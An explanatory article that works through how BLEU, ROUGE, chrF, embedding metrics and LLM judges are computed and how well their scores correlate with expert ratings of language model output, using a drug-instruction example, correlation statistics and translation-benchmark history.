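# Do text-similarity metrics such as BLEU, ROUGE, chrF and embedding cosine similarity predict expert ratings of language model output?

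## What do BLEU, ROUGE, chrF and embedding similarity measure?

A text-similarity metric scores one text by how closely it resembles another. When developers test a language model, they use the metric to compare the model's output with a *reference*, which is an answer, translation or summary that someone has already accepted as good. The score usually ranges from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100, and developers take a higher score as a sign of better output.

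The practice began in machine translation. Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU, still the best-known of these metrics, in 2002 because human evaluation was slow and expensive, according to *TensorBLEU* (2025). Banerjee and Lavie (2005) gave much the same reason for automatic scoring in *METEOR*. Developers don't have to hire trained bilingual evaluators, and they can rerun the scores after every change to a system. BLEU also gives the same score every time for the same output, reference and settings, which no panel of human raters can guarantee. Automatic scoring can even be used while a model is still in training, when human raters could not keep up, and *TensorBLEU* is software that scores each sentence on a graphics processor for this purpose.

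Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) point out in *G-EVAL* that references are costly to collect for each new task. With references in hand, scoring another thousand outputs costs almost nothing, and such metrics are now used well beyond translation. *Instructor-Worker Large Language Model System for Policy Recommendation* (2025), for example, describes a system that analyses air quality during the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025. The paper scores the system's text with BERTScore, which compares words using a neural network's representations of them, on the ground that the metric is "highly correlated with human judgment". BERTScore first earned this reputation in experiments on translations and image captions, and the correlation may not hold for policy advice or medical answers.

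Lexical metrics such as BLEU, ROUGE and chrF count the strings of words or characters that two texts share. Embedding metrics use a neural network to represent each text as lists of numbers, then compare those numbers. Learned metrics are models trained on human ratings to predict the rating of a new output. Entailment-based metrics test whether a source or reference supports the output's claims. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to give a rating.

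Precision and recall appear in nearly all the lexical and embedding formulas. *Precision* is the share of the output that matches the reference, and *recall* is the share of the reference that appears in the output. Padding an answer lowers its precision, and truncating it lowers its recall. F1 = 2PR / (P + R), the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is high only if both are high.

The calculations in this section all use one example. The reference is the eight-word sentence "The patient should take the tablet with food". Output A, "The patient should not take the tablet with food", adds one word and reverses the instruction. Output B, "Swallow each pill during a meal", gives the same instruction as the reference but shares no words with it.

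### BLEU

BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy) is based mainly on n-gram precision, the share of n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) in the output that also occur in the reference. To keep repeated words from inflating the score, BLEU clips the count so that each occurrence of an n-gram in the reference can be matched only once. If the reference contains "the" twice, clipping lowers the single-word precision of the output "the the the the" from 4/4 to 2/4.

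The full score is

$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \mathrm{BP} \times \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n \log p_n\right)$$

Here $p_n$ is the clipped precision for n-grams of length n. N is usually 4 and each weight $w_n$ is then 1/4, so the exponential is the geometric mean of the four precisions, the fourth root of their product. BP, the brevity penalty, equals 1 when the output's length c exceeds the reference's length r, and $e^{1-r/c}$ otherwise.

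Eight of output A's nine words match the reference. Six of its eight two-word runs match, all except "should not" and "not take". Four of its seven three-word runs and two of its six four-word runs also match. BLEU takes the fourth root of the product of these precisions, 8/9, 6/8, 4/7 and 2/6. The product is 0.127, and no brevity penalty applies because the output is longer than the reference. Output A therefore scores about 0.60, although it gives the opposite of the right instruction. Output B matches nothing and scores 0.

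BLEU uses the brevity penalty in place of recall. Banerjee and Lavie explain that BLEU leaves recall out because it can compare an output with several references at once, which makes it unclear which n-grams the output should contain. They did not think the penalty was an adequate substitute. An Output C that reads "The patient should take the tablet" leaves out "with food". Every n-gram in it occurs in the reference, so all four precisions equal 1 and only the brevity penalty lowers the score, to $e^{1-8/6}$, or 0.72. Any other six consecutive words from the reference would get the same score, whatever they left out.

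The geometric mean is also zero whenever any one of its terms is zero. "The patient must take each tablet with food" is a fair rewording of the reference, and six of its eight words match. But no run of four words matches, so its BLEU is 0, the same as for gibberish. Banerjee and Lavie warn that scores for single sentences can be meaningless for this reason. BLEU's counts are meant to be pooled over a whole test set, where at least some four-word runs will nearly always match. Programs that apply BLEU to single sentences usually smooth the counts, for instance by adding a small amount to each, so that one zero doesn't make the whole score zero. The size of that amount then affects the score.

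BLEU is repeatable if everyone uses the same settings, of which smoothing is only one. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, found differences of up to 1.8 points (on a scale of 0 to 100) between commonly used configurations. The main cause was variation in how researchers normalised the reference and split it into tokens, meaning words and punctuation marks. Post's remedy was SacreBLEU, a tool that standardises how the reference is processed. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), a review of 769 papers, found that researchers were still copying BLEU scores from earlier papers and comparing them with their own. It also showed that normalising punctuation and using an aggressive tokenizer together raised the BLEU score of the same translations by several points.

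### ROUGE

Lin introduced ROUGE in 2004 for summaries, where the natural worry is that the text has missed something. ROUGE-N accordingly began as a measure of recall:

$$\text{ROUGE-N recall} = \frac{\text{number of n-grams in common}}{\text{number of n-grams in the reference}}$$

Precision has the same numerator and divides by the number of n-grams in the output. Current software usually reports precision, recall and F1, and most papers quote F1. ROUGE-1 uses single words and ROUGE-2 uses word pairs.

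For Output A, ROUGE-1 recall is 8/8 and precision is 8/9, which gives an F1 of 0.94. For pairs of words, recall is 6/7, precision is 6/8 and F1 is 0.80. Output B scores 0 on all six. Whether a developer reads recall, precision or F1 matters a good deal. Output A has perfect ROUGE-1 recall because it contains all eight of the reference's words, and the inserted word doesn't change that.

ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence instead of n-grams. This is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Recall is the length of that series divided by the length of the reference, and precision is its length divided by that of the output. Output A contains every word of the reference in order, with a gap at "not", so its ROUGE-L F1 is again 0.94. ROUGE-L does penalise rearrangement. "With food the patient should take the tablet" has a ROUGE-1 of 1.0,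 but its longest common subsequence is six words long and its ROUGE-L is 0.75, although the advice is the same.

*MoverScore* (Zhao, Peyrard and colleagues, 2019) lists two more ROUGE variants, one that also counts pairs of words up to four words apart and one that uses a weighted form of the longest common subsequence. The paper also raises a problem that no variant solves. Large summarization datasets such as CNN/Daily Mail supply only one reference per article, so a summary that selects or phrases things differently has no other reference to match.

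### chrF

Popović's chrF, from 2015, moves the comparison from words to characters. The program collects every run of one to six characters in each text, computes precision and recall for each length, and averages each of them over the six lengths to get chrP and chrR. It then combines them:

$$\mathrm{chrF}_\beta = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{\mathrm{chrP}\times\mathrm{chrR}}{\beta^2\,\mathrm{chrP}+\mathrm{chrR}}$$

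The parameter β sets how much recall counts relative to precision. According to *chrF (character n-gram F-score)*, a documentation page from the translation vendor Language Weaver, the usual settings are six characters and β = 2, which gives recall four times the weight of precision in the harmonic mean. A variant called chrF++ adds single words and word pairs.

chrF penalizes differences in word endings less than BLEU and ROUGE do because it compares runs of characters. If an output has "tablets" where the reference has "tablet", BLEU and ROUGE count a mismatch (unless the program first strips word endings), but every character run in "tablet" also occurs in "tablets". This helps most in languages whose words change form a lot, but it doesn't help with synonyms. When spaces are left out, as SacreBLEU does by default, Output A has a chrF of 0.91 and Output B has a chrF of 0.08. Output B's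 score comes from spelling and is unrelated to the advice it shares with the reference. Output B and the reference have sixteen letters in common and one two-letter run, the "ld" in "should", which also appears where "pill" meets "during" once the space is removed.

METEOR, by Banerjee and Lavie, matches words but takes some account of meaning. It pairs identical words first, then words with the same stem, then synonyms from a dictionary. The score combines precision and recall, with much more weight on recall, and is reduced by up to half if the matched words are scattered in many separate pieces. Under the original formula, Output A scores 0.98, and Output B scores about 0.06 if "pill" and "tablet" are the only synonyms matched.

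| Output | BLEU | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 | ROUGE-L F1 | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "The patient should not take the tablet with food" | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| B: "Swallow each pill during a meal" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| C: "The patient should take the tablet" | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

All five metrics score the reversed instruction far above the correct paraphrase. BLEU and ROUGE-2 score the incomplete instruction above the reversed one, while ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L and chrF do the opposite. Inserting a word mid-sentence breaks several of the longer matching word sequences, whereas cutting words from the end leaves the remaining sequences intact. A pharmacist would also have a view on which instruction is worse, but none of the formulas include anything relevant to that judgment.

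### BERTScore and sentence embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers by which a neural network represents a word or a text, arranged so that similar meanings tend to lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two such lists u and v:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

It is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

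In *BERTScore*, Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) proposed a metric meant to handle paraphrases better. Their example uses the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU and METEOR both score "people like visiting places abroad" above the correct paraphrase, "consumers prefer imported cars", because the paraphrase shares only the word "cars" with the reference, while the other sentence shares "people like". BERTScore replaces exact word matching with a graded measure of similarity.

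First, a pretrained network such as BERT turns each token of the output and of the reference into an embedding. These embeddings are contextual: the network computes them from the whole sentence, so "take" in "take the tablet" and "take" in "take a seat" get different numbers. Next, the program computes the cosine between every token of the output and every token of the reference. Then it matches greedily, pairing each token with its most similar counterpart on the other side, whether or not some other token has already used that counterpart. Suppose the reference has K tokens and the output L, and let $c_{kl}$ be the cosine between the k-th token of the reference and the l-th token of the output. Then

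$$R = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max_{l}\, c_{kl} \qquad P = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\max_{k}\, c_{kl}$$

and F1 is their harmonic mean as before. The structure is that of ROUGE-1, with a degree of similarity where ROUGE-1 has a yes or no.

BERTScore can optionally weight tokens by rarity, so that a word found in few of the references counts for more than a common one. It can also rescale its scores to make them easier to interpret. Raw scores fall in a narrow band, and even unrelated sentences score well above 0, so a raw 0.91 does not mean that an output is 91 percent right. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimated a baseline b for each language and model from a million random pairs of sentences, and rescaled the score to (score − b) / (1 − b). If b were 0.85, a raw score of 0.91 would become 0.40. Rescaling does not change the order of outputs, so it cannot affect how well BERTScore agrees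 with a human ranking.

Zhao and colleagues' MoverScore is closely related to BERTScore. BERTScore matches each token to the single nearest token in the other text, while MoverScore compares the texts as wholes and can split one word's weight among several words. It finds the way to transform one text into the other that minimizes the total distance between embeddings, weighted by the amount moved. It is named after the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one heap of soil into another.

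Sentence-embedding cosine similarity uses a neural network to produce one embedding for the whole output and one for the whole reference, and the score is the cosine between the two. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) showed that the choice of network matters a great deal. The comparison used seven sets of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity of meaning, and Spearman correlation, which measures agreement in rank and runs from -1 to 1. Averaging the token embeddings of plain BERT gave a mean correlation of 0.55 with the human ratings, lower than the 0.61 from an older method with one fixed embedding per word. Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT with further training on pairs of sentences, reached 0.77 in its best configuration.

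This is a respectable result, but the people in those datasets rated how similar two sentences were in meaning, not whether either was correct, complete or useful, which is what a developer usually wants to know. An embedding also compresses a whole text into one list of numbers, which can lose detail. Reimers and Gurevych encountered this problem with pairs of arguments from online debates, which had to share both a claim and the reasoning for it to be rated highly. On topics absent from the training data, their smaller model had a correlation of 0.51 with the ratings, against 0.57 for a BERT model of the same size that processed both arguments together and could compare them word by word.

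In the tablet example, BERTScore is unlikely to rank Output B above Output A, though the actual scores would have to be measured with a particular network. Output A contains all eight words of the reference, so its recall should stay close to 1, reduced only as far as "not" shifts the embeddings of the words around it. Its precision should also stay high, because "not" is the only word without a good match. If the other eight words matched perfectly, precision would still be 8/9 even with a cosine of 0 for "not". Weighting words by rarity would probably shrink the loss, since "not" is common in most collections of text. Output B should do much better than it does on BLEU or ROUGE, because "pill" has a similar embedding to "tablet" and "meal" to "food", but these matches should still score lower than Output A's identical words.

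The order is harder to guess with sentence embeddings. Reimers and Gurevych trained some of their models on sentence pairs labeled "contradiction", "entailment" or "neutral", so representing a "not" would have helped those models during training. However, a separate layer of learned weights predicted the label from both embeddings and the difference between them. That layer could detect a contradiction from a few coordinates that barely affect the cosine, and the metric uses only the cosine. A sentence about a patient, a tablet and food can therefore have a high cosine similarity with its negation.

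### Learned metrics, entailment and LLM judges

Researchers often report several kinds of metric together. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) uses BLEU, the learned metric BLEURT and an LLM evaluator, and acknowledges that BLEU handles valid paraphrases poorly. The newer kinds, learned metrics and LLM evaluators, do not equate closeness to a reference with quality, or at least they use data or a model to determine which differences matter.

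A learned metric is trained on human ratings. In *COMET*, Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) pass the source sentence, the translation and the reference through a multilingual network. They train it either to predict the translation's human evaluation score or to place the better of two translations nearer to the source and the reference. *BLEURT* (2020) does something similar with BERT for English text. Before using any human ratings, its developers train it on Wikipedia sentences that they have damaged or reworded by machine. *Evaluation of Question Answering Systems* (2022) explains that BLEURT learns to predict BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore, among other things, at this stage. A learned metric can learn to treat an inserted "not" as a serious error if the raters did. Zhang and colleagues note that the ratings are expensive and that a metric fitted to one kind of text may do badly on another.

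Entailment-based metrics measure something narrower than similarity, namely whether the source or reference supports a statement. In *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021), a model estimates the probability that each document sentence entails each summary sentence. The simplest version of SummaC takes the highest probability for each summary sentence and averages them. In the paper's worked example, the three sentences of a summary have highest probabilities of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. These average to 0.67, and the 0.04 identifies the unsupported sentence. When the same kind of model was given the whole document and the whole summary at once, it estimated the probability of support at 0.91. AlignScore works similarly, according to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024). It splits the source into chunks of roughly 350 tokens, scores each output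 sentence against every chunk, and averages the best scores. In principle, Output A is the easy case for such a metric, because these models have an explicit category for contradiction and Laban and colleagues list negation among the errors to catch.

LLM judges came into wide use after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) proposed them for comparing chatbots. In Liu and colleagues' G-Eval, the prompt gives the model a task and a criterion such as coherence, and the model writes its own evaluation steps before filling in a score from 1 to 5. The final score is the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives to each. This method removes the main expense of the older metrics because it needs no reference, but it introduces new distortions. G-Eval scored summaries by GPT-3.5 above human-written ones even when human judges preferred the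 latter, and *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) lists a bias based on an answer's position and a bias towards long answers.

References have since come back into use as input to judges. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) tests two ways of giving a reference to a judge that chooses between two outputs. One prompt instructs the judge to use the reference as an example of good content and quality while still checking each output against the original instruction. The other, RefMatch, instructs it to choose whichever output is more similar to the reference, which makes the judge a similarity metric, although one that can treat "pill" and "tablet" as the same thing. *SurveyEval* (2025), which grades machine-written surveys of academic literature, gives the judge a human-written survey on the same topic as an anchor, because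 judges with only a scoring guide tend to be lenient and to give long texts scores that bunch together at the top of the scale.

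## What would count as predicting an expert's rating?

A metric predicts expert ratings if the outputs it scores highly tend to be the ones experts rate highly. Researchers test this with a *meta-evaluation*. They collect outputs from one or more systems, obtain a reference for each input, and recruit people to rate every output on a fixed scale. They then run the metric on the same outputs and calculate the correlation between its scores and the ratings.

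*Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026) describes a small example from the telecommunications company Orange, where employees wrote 96 questions about internal business documents, along with reference answers. A system retrieved passages from the documents and passed them to GPT-3.5, which answered the questions. Two employees with expertise in language models then rated each answer from 1 to 5. A 5 meant the answer was factual and relevant, with the right amount of detail. A 4 meant it was factual but lacked useful information or buried it in trivia. A 3 meant it had small errors, a 2 meant it was factually incorrect, and a 1 meant it was off-topic.

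"I don't know" also got a 3 if the reference contained the answer, so admitting ignorance scores higher than making a false statement. Word-overlap metrics will usually reverse that order, because "I don't know" shares almost no words with a typical reference, while a false answer may differ from the reference by a single number.

### What the raters judge

Brabant's scale combines hallucination, completeness and usefulness into one number. Many studies rate them separately, but their definitions differ. In *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (2025), Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues reviewed 64 human evaluations of hallucination published from 2019 to 2024. Most compared the output with the model's source text. Only seven papers checked it against outside knowledge, and in 11 the standard was unclear.

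Suppose a summary of a drug leaflet adds a warning about grapefruit juice that is true but isn't in the leaflet. A rater who checks the summary against the leaflet should mark the warning as a hallucination, but a rater who checks it against medical knowledge should not. One clinical definition of hallucination in the review also included missing information that could lead to treatment errors, which other researchers would call incompleteness.

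Completeness depends on who decides what an answer needs to contain. If raters use the reference as a checklist, their ratings will partly measure how much of the reference the answer covers, as ROUGE recall does, but raters who rely on their own expertise may want facts that the reference leaves out. Usefulness is even less well defined. On Brabant's scale it depends on the amount and relevance of detail, but a nurse and a patient could reasonably disagree about how much detail is right.

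Who the raters are also matters. In Schmidtová and colleagues' review, students and crowd workers were the most common raters, followed closely by experts. Twelve papers did not identify their raters, and 27 reported no inter-rater agreement.

### Pearson, Spearman and Kendall

Suppose that an expert and a metric score five outputs as follows.

| Output | Expert rating | Expert rank | Metric score | Metric rank |
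|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.30 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.20 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.10 | 5 |

Pearson r measures how closely the points follow a straight line. If x is the rating and y the score, then

$$r = \frac{\sum (x-\bar{x})(y-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x-\bar{x})^2 \sum (y-\bar{y})^2}}$$

The numerator here is 1.10 and the two sums under the root are 10 and 0.457, so r is 0.51.

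Spearman's rho uses only the ranks. If there are no ties, it equals $1 - 6\sum d^2 / (n(n^2-1))$, where d is the difference between an output's two ranks and n is the number of outputs. Four of the five outputs have ranks that differ by one, so rho is 1 − 24/120, or 0.80.

Kendall tau compares how the expert and the metric order each pair of outputs. Five outputs make ten pairs, and the expert and the metric agree on eight of them and disagree on two. Tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, which gives (8 − 2)/10, or 0.60.

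Pearson r is the lowest of the three because output 2's score is far above the others (perhaps it nearly copies the reference). If its score were 0.35, Pearson r would rise to 0.82, and rho and tau would stay the same. A tau of 0.60 in one study is not necessarily worse than a rho of 0.80 in another, since both can describe the same ranking.

Real ratings contain many ties. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond correlation* that if raters use a five-point scale for 100 outputs, at least 20 must share a rating. One version of tau adjusts for ties, but researchers still dispute how well rank correlations work with this many ties.

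### Items and systems

An item-level correlation compares metric scores with expert ratings across individual outputs. A system-level correlation averages each system's scores and ratings, then compares the averages. SummEval, a widely used dataset of news summaries, has 16 systems and 100 articles, so an item-level correlation can use 1,600 data points, while a system-level one has only 16. System-level correlations are often higher because averaging cancels much of the noise in single scores.

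A developer deciding whether one answer is safe to show a customer needs the item-level figure. But BLEU and ROUGE first gained their reputations from system-level results, according to a table of early validation studies in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025).

Researchers may calculate item-level correlations across all the outputs pooled together, or they may correlate different systems' scores on each input and then average the correlations. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) calls these versions "Global" and "Segment-Wise", a segment being the translation field's word for an item. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) adds a version calculated within one system at a time, which it confusingly calls "item level".

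Pooling can give a useless metric a respectable correlation. Brabant imagines a metric that measures only a question's difficulty. Easy questions tend to get better answers, so this metric would correlate with the ratings, yet it would give every system the same score. Brabant's own study had only one system and could not rule out such an effect. One of its metrics, designed to assess the retrieved passages, correlated at nearly 0.7 with the ratings of the answers, which Brabant found implausibly high. Comparing several systems' answers to the same question removes the problem.

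These choices can change which metric ranks highest. Gao and colleagues combined four ways of grouping the scores with the three coefficients and used each of the 12 combinations to rank 32 metrics on SummEval. No two combinations produced the same ranking, and changing the grouping altered the ranking more than changing the coefficient did.

### How much a coefficient is worth

The square of Pearson r is the share of variance in one set of scores that a linear relation with the other set accounts for. An r of 0.37 means that a metric accounts for about 14 percent of the variance in the experts' ratings. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve and two outputs are picked at random, the experts will prefer the output with the higher metric score about 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

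The coefficient is only an estimate. The usual 95 percent interval comes from converting r to $z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$, which has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$ for n independent items. For r = 0.37 and n = 32, z is 0.388 and its standard error is 0.186. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives an interval from 0.02 to 0.64, which is wide enough to include both a nearly worthless metric and a fairly good one. With 100 items the interval would run from 0.19 to 0.53, and with 1,000 from 0.32 to 0.42.

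This works only if the items are independent. Thirty-two answers from four models to the same eight questions carry less information than answers to 32 different questions. Researchers often use a *bootstrap* instead, which recalculates the correlation on many random resamples of the data. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, resampled SummEval by article, keeping the 16 summaries of each article together. Even ordinary bootstrap intervals can be wide. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports an interval from 0.18 to 0.49 for one LLM judge with an r of 0.34.

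### The ceiling set by disagreement between raters

Raters disagree, and no metric can predict the random part of their disagreement. Suppose that each rating is the sum of the quality on which raters would agree in the long run and some independent noise. *Reliability* is the share of the variance in the ratings that comes from the agreed quality. A perfect metric would recover that quality exactly, and its correlation with the ratings would be

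$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{agreed quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{observed ratings})}} = \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

If the reliability is 0.4, the ceiling is about 0.63. An observed r of 0.37 would then be 59 percent of what is possible, which is a good deal more respectable than 0.37 looks on its own. (A small sample can exceed the ceiling by luck.)

Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, derives a way to estimate this ceiling for datasets where some items have more or noisier ratings than others. The square of the ceiling should equal the correlation between two separate rounds of rating, and Cumlin tested this by splitting the raters of four datasets in half. For a set of speech recordings, the predicted and actual correlations were both 0.80. In the worst match, they were 0.26 and 0.30. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with three ratings each.

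Averaging over more raters raises the ceiling. If one rater has reliability $R_1$, the average of k similar raters has reliability $kR_1/(1+(k-1)R_1)$. For three raters with reliabilities of 0.4 each, the average has a reliability of 0.67 and a ceiling of 0.82. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), single raters had reliabilities of only 0.49 to 0.55, but their average ratings were acceptably reliable.

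The ceiling is higher than the correlation between two raters, though studies sometimes treat them as the same. Brabant's two raters correlated at 0.85, and Brabant took this as an estimate of the best a metric could do. If the raters were equally reliable, their average had a reliability of 0.92, and the ceiling was about 0.96. The difference can be much larger. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), the average of 80 people's fluency ratings is so reliable that the ceiling is 0.99, but a single trained rater correlates with that average at only 0.62. An automatic score could beat a typical human rater and still be far below the ceiling.

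Noise in human labels can also make a metric look better than it is. Elangovan and colleagues compared labels from Claude 3 Sonnet with human labels on whether one sentence follows from another. Over the whole dataset, the model agreed with the human majority about as well as people agreed with each other (0.72 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). On the 58 percent of items where every person gave the same label, human agreement was 1.00 by definition and the model's was 0.83. The model appeared to match people overall because of the items on which people disagreed. When two people give different labels, a third label, even a random one, cannot agree with them less than they agree with each other.

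High reliability doesn't show that raters are measuring the right thing. SummEval has ratings from three experts and five crowd workers for the same summaries, and both groups' average ratings have a reliability of roughly 0.8. Narayanan found that an LLM judge's ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.43 to 0.61, depending on which quality was rated, but with the crowd workers' at only 0.03 to 0.07. The experts' ratings predicted the crowd workers' no better than the judge's did.

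The system that wrote the summary explained 18 to 34 percent of the variance in the experts' ratings but hardly any of the variance in the crowd workers' ratings, which varied with the article instead. Expertise may not fully explain this difference, because although both groups had the same instructions, the experts rated in two rounds and could see each other's first scores before the second. A correlation with "human judgment" is therefore hard to interpret unless the study reports who the raters were.

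### Range restriction

A correlation also depends on how much the outputs differ in quality. It is easy to distinguish gibberish from a good answer and much harder to distinguish a good answer from a slightly better one. If the ratings' standard deviation shrinks to a fraction u of its former size, and the metric's scatter around the trend stays the same, r becomes

$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

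If a metric's correlation with the ratings is 0.60 on a mixed set of outputs, the same metric's correlation falls to 0.35 when the spread of the ratings halves. The ceiling also falls, because the same rater noise makes up more of the variance. In Cumlin's speech-quality example, a model's correlation dropped from 0.87 on all recordings to 0.62 on clean ones, and the ceiling dropped from 0.95 to 0.82.

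This problem is familiar from older systems. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) objects that test sets mix very good and very bad systems, so metrics get credit for comparisons that nobody needs help with. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) notes that a single terrible system can inflate Pearson r arbitrarily. Conversely, in a study of strong models where nearly every output gets a 4 or a 5, a weak correlation may mean that the metric is bad, or only that the ratings varied too little to predict.

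### The Alternative Annotator Test

A developer can't tell from the value of r alone whether they can stop paying experts. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a direct test of whether an automatic rater can stand in for a human one. The test requires at least three people to rate the same set of outputs, usually 50 to 100 outputs, and works as follows.

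1. Set one human rater aside. For each output, measure how far the automatic rating is from the remaining people's ratings, and how far the excluded person's rating is from them.
2. Calculate the share of outputs on which the automatic rater is at least as close as the excluded person, and the share on which the person is at least as close as the automatic rater. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether the automatic rater's share is significantly greater than the person's share minus a margin. The margin reflects the cost of human ratings. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers.
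4. Repeat this for every human rater, and correct for having run several tests.
5. Calculate the proportion of human raters against whom the automatic rater succeeded. It passes if this *winning rate* is at least 0.5.

Suppose that on 100 outputs the automatic rater is at least as close as an expert on 70, and the expert is at least as close on 75. The expert's rate is 0.05 higher. The automatic rater still succeeds with a margin of 0.2 (p is about 0.02 before the correction), but it fails with a margin of 0.1. The result therefore depends heavily on the margin. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments on ten datasets, almost every LLM passed with margins above 0.3 and almost none with margins below 0.05. On nine of the datasets, at least one LLM passed with the recommended margins when given a suitable prompt.

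Passing is also different from correlating well. On SummEval, GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.54 with the experts but was at least as close as a human rater only 48 percent of the time. A small Mistral model had a correlation of 0.12 but reached 62 percent. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to most outputs getting the same rating, since a rater who gives that rating indiscriminately will usually be close to everyone else.

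The test cannot be applied to BLEU or BERTScore as it stands, because a score of 0.40 is not a rating from 1 to 5. For cases where only the order matters, Calderon and colleagues suggest replacing each rater's scores with ranks, though their own experiments cover only LLMs.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that the same people rate everything. The test replaces one human rating per output with the automatic one and checks whether agreement within the panel falls. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10 percent for the automatic rater to pass. LLMs passed in 35 percent of 201 pairings of model and dataset, and in 47 percent when each used its best prompt. Omar and colleagues advise against running the test if human agreement is below 0.2, because there is then little shared judgment to preserve.

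### Fixed cut-offs

Some papers judge the raw score against a threshold instead of comparing it with raters' judgments. Khan and Filkov (2026), in *Leveraging Language Models to Discover Evidence-Based Actions for OSS Sustainability*, use LLMs to extract recommendations for open-source projects from 829 research papers. They report that recent studies treat a BERTScore above 0.6, a BLEU-4 or ROUGE-L above 0.4, and a METEOR above 0.5 as signs of very good performance. But they acknowledge that no threshold is universally accepted, and they call the metrics a weak proxy for quality. They use the metrics only to choose between models and rely on human checks for the rest.

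In the tablet example, the sentence that reverses the instruction clears the BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR thresholds, and the correct paraphrase fails all three.

BERTScore's threshold has no fixed meaning, because the score may be raw or rescaled. With a baseline of 0.85, a raw 0.6 is worse than random, while a rescaled 0.6 corresponds to a raw 0.94, which is a demanding standard. BLEU scores also change with the software settings, and scores on all these metrics depend on how many good ways there are to phrase an answer.

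A high correlation with experts wouldn't justify a general threshold either, because r stays the same if every metric score rises by 0.2. A developer who needs a threshold has to derive it from expert ratings of similar outputs, computing the metric with the same software and settings, and then check it on outputs that weren't used to choose it.

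## How well do they work in translation and summarization?

Text-similarity metrics ought to do best in translation and summarization. Researchers designed BLEU and chrF for translation and ROUGE for summaries, the standard test sets come with references, and a good output should have much the same content as the reference. Early results were excellent, but the best came from comparing whole systems, and later tests were much less favourable.

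### The first validations

Papineni and colleagues tested BLEU in 2002 on five English versions of the same Chinese news stories, three from machine translation systems and two from people. Two groups of ten people rated sentences from each version on a scale of 1 to 5. BLEU correlated at 0.99 with the average ratings of the group that knew only English, and at 0.96 with those of the group that also knew Chinese. Each correlation was based on only five data points, so the 95 percent confidence interval around 0.96 runs from 0.51 to nearly 1. Including human translations also made the test easier, because any reasonable metric should have scored them above the machine translations of 2002.

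Lin validated ROUGE in 2004 on systems from the Document Understanding Conferences, a series of summarization competitions. ROUGE correlated strongly with the systems' average human scores for summaries of single documents, but Lin found correlations in the high 0.9s hard to reach for summaries of several documents. The human assessors scored coverage, meaning how much of a human-written summary the system's summary contained, so they were comparing outputs with a reference, much as ROUGE does. Experts judging accuracy or usefulness might have scored the same systems differently.

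Popović tested chrF in 2015 on three years of data from WMT, an annual machine translation conference that also runs a competition for metrics. On single segments translated out of English, a version of chrF that gave extra weight to recall correlated better with human rankings than the best metrics in the 2014 competition. Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on a much larger sample, with outputs from 363 translation and image-captioning systems, and also found higher correlations than for existing metrics.

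These studies used different raters, coefficients and levels of comparison, so their numbers can't be compared to determine which metric is best. Oliva and colleagues concluded in their 2025 survey that researchers still have no common procedure for validating metrics, and that a metric's correlation with human judgment varies by task and dataset.

### Later tests

The metrics predicted human ratings less well as translation systems improved. In WMT's 2022 competition, learned metrics clearly beat BLEU and chrF on translations from English into German and Russian and from Chinese into English, and the organisers judged that overlap metrics correlate poorly with human ratings. In 2024, BLEU averaged 0.589 and chrF 0.608 on the competition's combined measure. A baseline that received only the source text, and so could not tell good and bad translations of the same text apart, scored 0.513.

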